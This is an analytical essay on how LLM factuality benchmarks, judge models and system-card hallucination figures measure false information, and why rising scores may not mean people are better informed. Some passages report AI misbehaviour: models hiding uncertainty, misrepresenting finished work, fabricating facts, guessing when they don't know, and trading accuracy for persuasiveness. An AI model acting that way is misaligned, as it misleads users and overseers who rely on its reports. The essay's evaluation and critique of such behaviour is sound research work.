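The baseline labelled a claim "conflicting" whenever one piece of evidence seemed to support it and another to refute it. When the baseline was given the annotators' evidence, only 10% of these labels were correct, because it often mistook background information for a refutation. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports near-zero F1 scores on this verdict for a series of prototypes. The system's developers also tried to train a separate detector, but this failed because fewer than 7% of the training examples had the label.

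Overall accuracy gives developers little reason to fix this. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest on claims that combine text and images, in which 2.0% of the 352 test claims, or about seven, had conflicting evidence. A system that never used the conflicting-evidence verdict would lose at most two percentage points of accuracy.

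### Judges that take a side

Newer models do better but still often take a side when the evidence conflicts. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled "conflicting", with the evidence the annotators had collected. The models could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". Xu also tested them on 35 claims with too little evidence and 100 claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted.

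| Judge | Took a side despite conflicting evidence | Took a side despite too little evidence | Accuracy on clear claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 68% |

The instructions strongly encouraged the judge models to report conflicts by listing four situations that call for the "conflicting" verdict, ruling out "refutes" for such cases, and giving three worked examples. When Xu only named the four verdicts, the models took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. The instructions given to a judge can therefore affect how a benchmark treats disputes more than the choice of judge does.

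One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models voted "refutes", with an average confidence of 96%. Confidence was little help in finding such cases, because it averaged 90% when the panel wrongly took a side and 93% when it rightly took one.

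Xu also tested whether the models had failed to notice the conflict. In a new conversation, Xu gave each model the same claim and evidence and asked whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They reported a conflict for only 7.5% and 11.6%, respectively, of the clear claims they had judged correctly. Xu excluded the other two models because they often missed conflicts that they had reported in the first test. The result doesn't prove that the models had noticed the conflict when they gave their verdicts, since the second question directed them to look for it.

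According to Xu, models tested on ECON detect many conflicts but often favour one piece of evidence without giving a reason. A study of facts that change over time found that larger models can recognise that a fact may be outdated but still not adjust their answer.

A panel of the three older models, deciding by majority vote, took a side on 18.7% of the conflicting claims. When Xu instead reported a conflict if any one model flagged a conflict, that figure fell to 10.0%, but accuracy on clear claims also fell, from 78% to 67%.

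These rates depend on the AVeriTeC labels, and Xu planned an independent human check but did not complete it. The "conflicting" label also includes true claims that mislead by omission. A judge that marks one of these as supported has missed the omission, but hasn't necessarily ignored a disagreement between sources. The ranking of the judges also changed on a second test, which Xu built by combining older and newer versions of Wikipedia passages. On that test, gpt-oss-120b took a side least often.

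It is more useful to check whether a long answer tells the reader about the disagreement. Factual precision can't measure this, because an answer that gives only the ministry's figure and one that gives both figures can each get full marks. Xu describes NatConfQA, a benchmark that asks models to find pairs of conflicting answers and evaluates responses that present more than one answer.

### When the supplied document is wrong

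A grounding test can mark a true statement wrong when the source document contains an error. For example, the encyclopedia article about Edda Varnholm misprints the date of her flora as 1934 instead of 1936. If a user asks for a summary of the article, an answer with 1934 passes and one with 1936 fails. Jacovi and colleagues intend this, and they ban outside knowledge even when it conflicts with the document.

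The defence of scoring an answer only against the supplied document, even when the document is wrong, is that the test is meant to measure faithfulness to the document. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract, a witness statement or a rival's press release needs to know what it says, including the parts that are wrong. If a model silently corrected the text, the user would get a false picture of the document and might never notice the mistake in it. Judging whether the document is true is a separate task that needs other evidence. If a single score combined the two, a low score wouldn't show whether the model had misread the document or the document was wrong.

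This argument is strongest when the user knows that the answer only reports the document, but the test doesn't require the answer to make that clear. Both "The flora appeared in 1934" and "The article gives 1934 as the date" pass, although only the second is true. An answer that added "but other sources give 1936" would fail for using outside knowledge, even though many readers would want the warning. A vaguer warning, such as "This date may need checking", might pass as a disclaimer.

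Some of the material in FACTS Grounding probably contains disagreements, because Jacovi and colleagues let contractors use sets of reviews as well as single documents. If one customer says that a kettle leaks and another says that it doesn't, a grounded answer has to attribute both views or say that customers disagree. In such cases the test rewards handling disputes the way a reader would want.

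Jacovi and colleagues describe quality checks on the instructions, the difficulty of the requests and the readability of the documents, but not on the documents' accuracy.

### True claims in a misleading order

An answer can also mislead when every claim in it is true. The biography of "Dick Hanley", for example, combined facts about two men of that name. Chiang and Lee's D-FActScore scores such mixtures more strictly.

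Changing the order of events can also mislead readers, even when each event happened. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If an account puts the outing with John first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, and the reader may blame Amy.

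Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie from such stories. They took 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary texts, averaging about 260 words, and had GPT-4o-mini split each one into a list of events. They then shuffled the list and had the model write a new story one event at a time, treating each event as later than the one before. A formula controlled the amount of shuffling:

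> shuffle degree = pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs of events

A story with five events has ten pairs of events, and swapping two neighbouring events reverses one of them, giving a shuffle degree of 0.1. Zheng and colleagues made four versions of each story, from heavily shuffled (0.80 to 0.90) to barely changed (0.05 to 0.15). Annotators checked 200 of the misleading stories and found that, at each level, at least 96% had a different meaning from the original and at least 98% kept the same events.

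The researchers then tested whether automatic checkers scored the original summaries higher than the misleading ones. They used AUC-ROC, the chance that a checker will score a randomly chosen faithful text above a randomly chosen misleading one. A checker that guessed at random would get 50%.

| Checker | What it judges | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Separate claims | 50.5% |
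| AlignScore | Separate sentences | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | The whole text | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text | 64.2% |

FActScore did no better than chance. GPT-4o-mini scored almost 14 points higher when it read the whole text than when it judged separate claims for FActScore, so splitting the text into claims seems to remove the information needed to notice the shuffling. Reading the whole text was still unreliable, and GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 68.8% on the most heavily shuffled stories to 58.6% on the least shuffled.

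Zheng and colleagues also propose DoveScore, which checks individual facts and the order of events. It did more than eight points better than the best earlier method that splits the text, and about as well as GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text.

The experiment shows that claim-by-claim checkers can miss this kind of deception, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary answers contain it. The stories were mostly fiction, and the researchers reordered them on purpose. All the whole-text judges were fairly small models by current standards, so a stronger one might notice more. A stronger judge wouldn't solve the problem for FActScore, because it can't check the order of events if it only sees one event at a time.

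### Leaving out what matters

Omission is harder to detect than a wrong order because a checker needs a separate list of what the answer should have said, as it does for factual recall. AVeriTeC's fourth verdict covers omissions only within single claims, so it would not catch the biography of Mary I that fails to explain how she became queen.

FACTS Multimodal, the part of the FACTS suite with questions about images, has such a list. Its separate results for contradictions and for coverage of the essential facts show how much omissions matter:

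| Model | No contradictions | Enough essential facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.0% | 58.3% | 41.8% |

If the test counted only contradictions, GPT-5.1 would rank first of these three models and Gemini 2.5 Pro last. Counting omissions too reverses the order.

The coverage check is still lenient. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold at half of the essential facts, so an answer can pass with nearly half missing. The judge's coverage percentages correlated only moderately with human ones (0.64).

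The same method could test how an answer handles a dispute. For the shelling of Port Maren, annotators could list the ministry's figure and the rights group's figure as separate essential facts. An answer that gave only one would cover half of them, so it would fail only if the threshold were higher than half. Annotators would also have to decide which views belong on the list, and people who disagree about the event may disagree about that too.

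## Do rising scores mean less false information?

In most comparisons that developers publish, newer models make fewer false claims than older ones. Users will be better informed only if this improvement extends to the questions they ask and the versions they use, and if they keep checking answers that are usually right.

### Four quantities

"Less false information" can refer to four different quantities:

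| Quantity | Example | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per claim | 1 claim in 100 is wrong | FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore |
| Answers containing an error | 1 answer in 5 has at least one wrong claim | FACTS Grounding, for unsupported claims |
| Errors in real use | The wrong claims that people receive in a day | Samples of real conversations |
| False beliefs | The number of people who now believe a wrong dose | Experiments with human participants |

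Benchmarks measure only the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain an error, and they usually count claims without support as errors. The number of wrong claims people receive in real use also depends on what they ask and how often. If a new model makes half as many wrong claims per answer, and people respond by asking it three times as many questions, they will receive 50% more wrong claims. That total doesn't measure harm either, because they will also receive many more correct claims, and some of the extra questions would otherwise have gone to a worse source.

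*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, DeepMind's 2021 risk taxonomy, describes several harms from false output. People may believe false output or act on it, as when a patient follows bad medical advice. Over time, it may also weaken people's trust in shared information. According to the taxonomy, a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on the more accurate one.

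For example, suppose a model gets 10% of its claims wrong and its wary readers catch 95% of the errors. They accept one false claim for every 200 claims they read. If a better model gets only 2% wrong, but its readers trust it and catch a quarter of the errors, they accept three for every 200. These numbers are invented, but they show how readers could accept three times as many false claims from a model that makes a fifth as many errors.

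Marchal and colleagues, in DeepMind's 2024 report on AI assistants, add risks that counting false claims would not reveal. People may stop questioning an assistant they have come to trust, and an assistant can mislead by giving a selective account that suits the user's politics. On both views, a real reduction in false information would mean that fewer people believe or act on false claims, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. A lower error rate helps as long as people don't become much less careful.

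### GPT-5 on benchmark prompts and ChatGPT prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates for the same models on both benchmark prompts and prompts like those people send to ChatGPT. It compares GPT-5 thinking, which reasons before it answers, with its predecessor o3, and the faster GPT-5 main with its predecessor GPT-4o.

The benchmark prompts came from FActScore and the two halves of LongFact, which cover concepts and objects. The judge model, o3, listed the claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt, checked them in batches of ten with a web browser, and marked each one true, false or unsure. For the ChatGPT prompts, a judge with web access looked for minor and major errors.

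| Test | GPT-5 thinking | o3 | GPT-5 main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong claims, browsing on** | | | | |
| LongFact concepts | 0.7% | 4.5% | | |
| LongFact objects | 0.8% | 5.1% | | |
| FActScore | 1.0% | 5.7% | | |
| ChatGPT prompts | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| **Wrong claims, browsing off** | | | | |
| LongFact concepts | 1.1% | 5.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| LongFact objects | 1.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
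| FActScore | 3.7% | 24.2% | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| **ChatGPT prompts, browsing on** | | | | |
| Answers with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per answer | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

OpenAI found that, with browsing on, o3's share of wrong claims was about six times GPT-5 thinking's on the benchmark prompts and just under three times as high on the ChatGPT prompts. GPT-5 thinking's own share was between four and six times higher on the ChatGPT prompts than on the benchmark prompts, so its 1% on the benchmark greatly understates the chance that a claim in ChatGPT is wrong.

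The prompts are one likely reason. LongFact prompts the model to say everything it can about a well-documented subject, so the model can choose what to include. A person who asks whether two medicines interact, or what changed in a tax rule this year, needs a particular fact. But the judges also followed different procedures, so the difference in prompts may not explain the whole gap.

The models improved on ChatGPT prompts without saying much less. The figures imply that o3 made about 8.8 claims per answer, of which 1.1 were wrong, and that GPT-5 thinking made about 7.5, of which 0.3 were wrong. Wrong claims per answer fell by about 70%, while correct ones fell by 6%. For GPT-5 main, wrong claims fell by about 38% compared with GPT-4o, and correct ones by 13%.

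### When the benchmark and the traffic disagree

LongFact seems too easy to separate good models when they answer without browsing. OpenAI found error rates of about 1% for GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, and GPT-5 thinking did no better. Much of the improvement in the headline comparison therefore comes from using o3 as the baseline, since o3 made far more errors on these prompts than the older and simpler GPT-4o.

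FActScore prompts ask for biographies, which are harder to get right without browsing. In that setting, GPT-5 main had a slightly higher error rate than GPT-4o, at 6.9% against 5.6%. On ChatGPT prompts, its share of wrong claims was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and it had 44% fewer answers with a major error. Browsing was on for the ChatGPT prompts, which could explain part of the difference. A developer who relied on the biographies would have wrongly concluded that the new model was a little worse.

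These models do much worse on short questions. OpenAI reports that, without web access, GPT-5 thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, while o3 answered 54% correctly and 46% incorrectly. GPT-5 thinking gave only one percentage point more correct answers, and its error rate fell mostly because it declined to answer about 5% of the questions. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so its 40% error rate is no more typical of everyday use than LongFact's 1%.

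### How far to trust the judge

OpenAI had people check claims that the judge for the ChatGPT prompts had extracted, and they agreed with its verdicts on 75% of them. When staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the judge tended to be right and had caught errors the people missed. As with SAFE, reviewing only the disagreements can't reveal errors that both the judge and the people missed.

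The 75% agreement is also hard to reconcile with the low error rates. If the judge and the people each flagged only 5% of claims as wrong, they could disagree on at most 10%. To disagree on 25%, the shares they flagged must add up to at least 25%. If the judge flagged at least as many claims as the people did, it flagged at least 12.5%. The checked sample must therefore have contained many more suspected errors than GPT-5 thinking's typical answers, perhaps because it included answers from weaker models or extra claims that the judge had rejected. The result is weak evidence of how reliable the judge is when only 4.5% of claims are wrong.

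The judge also had to separate major errors from minor ones, which greatly affects the figures for whole answers. OpenAI reports that 4.8% of GPT-5 thinking's answers contained a major error. If the model made 7.5 claims per answer and each had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 29% of its answers would contain an error of some kind. Errors probably also cluster in a few bad answers, which would lower the 29%, but the 4.8% figure still doesn't mean that the other 95% of answers were free of errors.

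### More accurate claims, equally flawed answers

A model can make fewer errors per claim without producing more error-free answers. If an answer has *n* claims and each has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is:

> P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If an answer makes 20 claims and the error rate is 1%, the chance that a reader encounters at least one false claim is 18%. If a new model cuts the error rate by 23%, to 0.77%, but makes 26 claims, the chance is still 18%.

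This is close to what happened with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's individual claims are 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contain an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to the larger number of claims in GPT-5.5's answers. The first figure probably means that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%, because the share of correct claims couldn't rise by 23% if it was already above 81%.

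On that reading, the formula implies that GPT-5.5 made about a quarter more claims per answer. The number of wrong claims per answer would then have stayed almost the same, and the number of correct ones would have grown by roughly a quarter or more. This may suit someone researching an unfamiliar subject, but a reader who wanted one fact would get about as many errors and more text to read, and the extra claims could be filler.

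The newsletter writer karozieminski makes a similar point about research and regulatory work, where one invented citation can ruin a document. The article also quotes the testing company Artificial Analysis, which found that GPT-5.5 was more likely to answer when it didn't know the answer. A per-claim error rate can hide this guessing if the model also makes enough safe claims.

The opposite can happen when answers become shorter. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that error rates fell by roughly 60% on each of three sets of prompts. Van Weelie's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) reports that the new version was tuned for shorter, more direct answers, and that answers with at least one error became about 68% less common.

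Shorter answers could explain the difference between those two figures. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, the average answer shrank 21%, from 1,922 to 1,514 characters. If the number of claims fell by the same proportion and each claim was 60% less likely to be wrong, wrong claims per answer would fall by 68%. The match may be partly coincidental, because the health questions differ from the prompts used to measure errors. But it suggests that most of the improvement came from more accurate claims.

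On health questions, at least, the shorter answers weren't worse in other respects. GPT-5.6 Sol's HealthBench score rose from 50.9 to 52.1 before any adjustment for length, and its score on HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians, rose from 40.7 to 56.6. These scores should have fallen if the model had avoided errors by leaving out useful information.

### The test keeps changing

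It would be useful to know how the error rate on ordinary ChatGPT prompts has changed since August 2025. OpenAI's published figures can't answer this, because the test itself seems to have changed. Reporting on the system card for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, Aigazine gives these rates for prompts meant to resemble ChatGPT conversations:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
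|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking, August 2025 card | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 thinking, GPT-5.2 card | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 thinking, GPT-5.2 card | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, GPT-5.2 card | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the two cards, GPT-5 thinking's share of wrong claims fell by three quarters, while its share of answers with a major error rose by half. An improvement in the model wouldn't normally cause both changes. New prompts, a new judge, a finer way of splitting answers into claims, a different definition of "major" or updates to the model could all have contributed. The 4.5% from August and the 0.8% from December therefore shouldn't be joined on a graph as if they showed a more than fivefold improvement.

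The size of an improvement also depends on which model is the baseline. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, it announced that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5. Compared with GPT-5 in the same table, answers with a major error were only about 21% less common. In the system card, OpenAI more cautiously described GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

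The launch figure also came from a test with search on and reasoning effort at its maximum, settings few people use for everyday questions. For the August 2026 models, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting because the vast majority of use is at that setting. If OpenAI ran the hallucination tests the same way, the new results should be closer to what people experience, but they aren't comparable with the earlier results.

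OpenAI has also changed which conversations it uses. The GPT-5.5 results come from conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. These show how models handle questions that have led to errors before, but OpenAI warns that they are not representative of ordinary traffic. thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that a test built from the failures of existing models should also slightly favour any new one. Suppose an old model is weak on football and a new one is equally weak on chemistry. Most of the reported errors will be about football, so the new model will look better even though it makes just as many mistakes overall.

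OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) adds a check on whether a model repeats an error that a user reported. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the reported error significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but it made only slightly fewer errors overall. This suggests that some of its answers avoided the reported error but contained a different one.

In August 2026, OpenAI tested with a broader mix of prompts, taken from conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations with reported errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The high-stakes questions come closest to the harms that DeepMind's taxonomy describes. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller model that became the default for free users, cut error rates by over 60% on the high-stakes questions and by roughly 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI states that the error rates in these tests don't reflect how common errors are in ordinary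 use.

The hallucination sections of OpenAI's newest cards, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from September and October, have gone back to a single type of test, which covers only cases flagged by users. They don't continue the earlier series of scores on LongFact, FActScore or representative ChatGPT prompts, although OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* advertises Astra's factuality as state of the art. Google's FACTS Grounding scores have a similar break, because a change of judges lowered the scores of the same models.

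### Errors in real use

People don't always get the latest or most accurate version of a model. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated the GPT-6 Luna model in the free version of ChatGPT to give shorter, less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated model had higher error rates than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's factuality measures. The updated model still made fewer errors than the August model. OpenAI gave the rates only in a chart.

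The update reached users on the free and cheaper Go plans and people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after they use up their allowance of the main model. A company's best published score can therefore improve while the answers many users receive get worse.

Shortening answers doesn't necessarily reduce errors. After the same update, health answers were about 12% shorter, down from an average of 3,361 characters to 2,970, but the length-adjusted HealthBench score fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder version of the test. Infobae doesn't report what caused the extra errors, and other changes in the update may be responsible.

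OpenAI has a method that could estimate errors in real use more directly, which it calls deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. Researchers take a random sample of past conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data.
2. They remove the last answer and have the new model write a replacement.
3. A judge model labels the new answers for particular kinds of bad behaviour.
4. The researchers do the same with the old model and compare the rates.

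To test the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The simulated rates of the types of deceptive behaviour it was tracking typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations, rather than a simulation with real data, removes some of this error.

OpenAI has used the method mainly to look for deception and banned content, and the results on deception are mixed. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would hide its uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. A similar test of GPT-5.5 had suggested that it fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that many of the apparent fabrications were false alarms that arose because personal details had been removed from the conversations. The method would estimate errors in real use much better than LongFact can if it were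 applied to every false claim. It would still miss what people ask next after a wrong answer, because it replaces only the last answer in a conversation.

### Outside tests of assistants

Journalists and media organisations have tested the assistants people use and found many more problems than the developers' benchmarks suggest. In the largest such study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, October 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major problems with accuracy in 20%. ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as the current pope after he had died.

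The 20% figure is the more comparable one to OpenAI's results, and it nearly matches the 20.6% of GPT-4o's answers to ChatGPT prompts that had a major error. The match is reassuring but may be a coincidence, since the study covered four assistants, asked only about news, and had journalists decide what counted as major. The 45% figure is broader because it includes answers that credit a statement to the wrong broadcaster or present an opinion as fact, even if every claim in them is true. FActScore and LongFact would give such answers a perfect score. The journalists also collected their answers before GPT-5 came out.

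News is harder than most benchmark subjects because the facts change. After a new pope is elected, a model that relies on older training data will name the previous one, and a model that searches has to identify which page is newer. FACTS Parametric and SimpleQA exclude facts that change, and LongFact questions are mostly about established subjects.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are already circulating. It puts each claim to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. Its results for ten leading chatbots got worse over a year:

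| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |

The rate of repeated falsehoods nearly doubled, but the chatbots also debunked more claims, because they stopped declining to answer. Among the prompts they answered, the share of false responses rose from 26% to 35%, so the fact that they declined to answer less often explains much of the increase but not all of it. NewsGuard attributes part of the problem to web search, which lets chatbots pick up false stories from unreliable sites soon after the stories appear.

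NewsGuard's 35% can't be compared with OpenAI's 1%. NewsGuard tests only a small number of claims, chosen because they are false and spreading, and a third of its prompts imitate a propagandist. Most people never write such prompts. However, LongFact and FActScore contain no prompts that push a false claim, so a model could score very well on them and still accept a false claim in a leading question.

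Newer models with search can also choose bad sources. InfoCity's *ChatGPT стал использовать Grokipedia в качестве источника ответов* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model, in tests by the Guardian. It did so in answers about Iran's political structures and about Richard Evans, a historian who was an expert witness in the libel case over David Irving's Holocaust denial. The answers included false information that others later refuted. The model didn't cite Grokipedia on better-known controversies, such as media bias against Donald Trump.

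A few handpicked questions can't show how often this happens, but they do show a weakness in automated checking. A judge model that searches the same web could find the same page and accept the claim. The scores wouldn't reflect these errors, which may become more common as AI-written reference pages multiply.

### What people come to believe

Accurate answers can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo try to talk each of about 2,200 Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true, one misleading and none false. The model's task was to argue against a false belief, so the result doesn't show what happens when people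 simply ask it questions.

In a 2024 study of fact-checking by language models, DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines along with ChatGPT's assessments of them. ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines, but on average its assessments didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and they believed false headlines more when its assessment was uncertain.

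That last effect is a problem for scoring rules that treat abstention as harmless. A response of "I'm not sure" contains no false claim, and Min and colleagues would leave it out of the average. But a reader may take it as a sign that the claim could be true, particularly if they expected the chatbot to spot a falsehood.

Persuasive answers also tend to be less accurate. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with facts and evidence, but the training methods and instructions that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

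This doesn't show that the false claims persuaded people. A model pushed to produce more evidence may run out of true claims that support its side. But it makes answers with many claims a particular concern, because F1@K and similar rules reward models for writing them. An answer with 40 supported claims and 10 false ones may be more convincing than one with five supported claims, and the reader has no easy way to find the false ones.

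### Are the gains real?

Browsing is a weak explanation for GPT-5's improvement. On biographies, it cut the share of wrong claims by about three quarters for both GPT-5 thinking and o3, but with browsing off, GPT-5 thinking still made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. Judges tend to favour their own answers, so using o3 as the judge should have made the gap smaller.

An inaccurate judge can't easily explain the gap on ChatGPT prompts either. Suppose that, for both models, the judge accepts a share *a* of wrong claims and rejects a share *b* of correct ones. By the formula from the FActScore section, the measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*), which can't be more than 1. The true gap between o3 and GPT-5 thinking would therefore be at least as large as the measured gap of 8.2 percentage points. The judge could have created a false gap only by treating the two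 models differently, for example if GPT-5 thinking made errors that look more plausible to a judge with a web browser. That is possible, especially if OpenAI used a similar judge in training, but the effect would have to be strong.

The size of the relative improvement is less certain. If the judge wrongly rejected 3% of correct claims and caught every wrong one, GPT-5 thinking's true error rate would be about 1.5% and o3's about 10%, a ratio of more than six instead of just under three. The results on the benchmark and the ChatGPT prompts might then agree better than they seem to. But if the benchmark's judge was too lenient, the smaller improvement could be more accurate. A human check of a few hundred claims from each model would help settle this.

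A stronger objection is that the prompts are easy, though this applies mainly to LongFact. When GPT-4o and GPT-5 thinking both have error rates of about 1% there, the remaining errors may be mostly judge mistakes and matters of interpretation. A fall from 1% to 0.5% would be almost no evidence that people are better informed.

Changes in graders are the most serious problem when comparing scores over several years. In 2023, FActScore's annotators found support for 58% of ChatGPT's claims, and in 2025 OpenAI found errors in only 1% of GPT-5 thinking's claims on prompts from the same benchmark. Models have clearly improved since 2023, but these two numbers don't show by how much, because the graders followed different rules and only GPT-5 thinking could browse. FActScore's annotators could use only Wikipedia and counted irrelevant claims against the model. OpenAI's judge searched the web, skipped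 irrelevant claims and could mark a claim "unsure" instead of false.

The best evidence that errors have really fallen comes from developers testing an old and a new model on the same realistic prompts with the same judge, as OpenAI did in August 2025 and August 2026. Both comparisons found large improvements, but OpenAI sells the models, and outsiders can't repeat the tests because the conversations are private. Anyone can inspect the prompts used in the outside tests, but the broadcasters' study predates these models, and NewsGuard's results worsened over a period that ended in the month GPT-5 was released.
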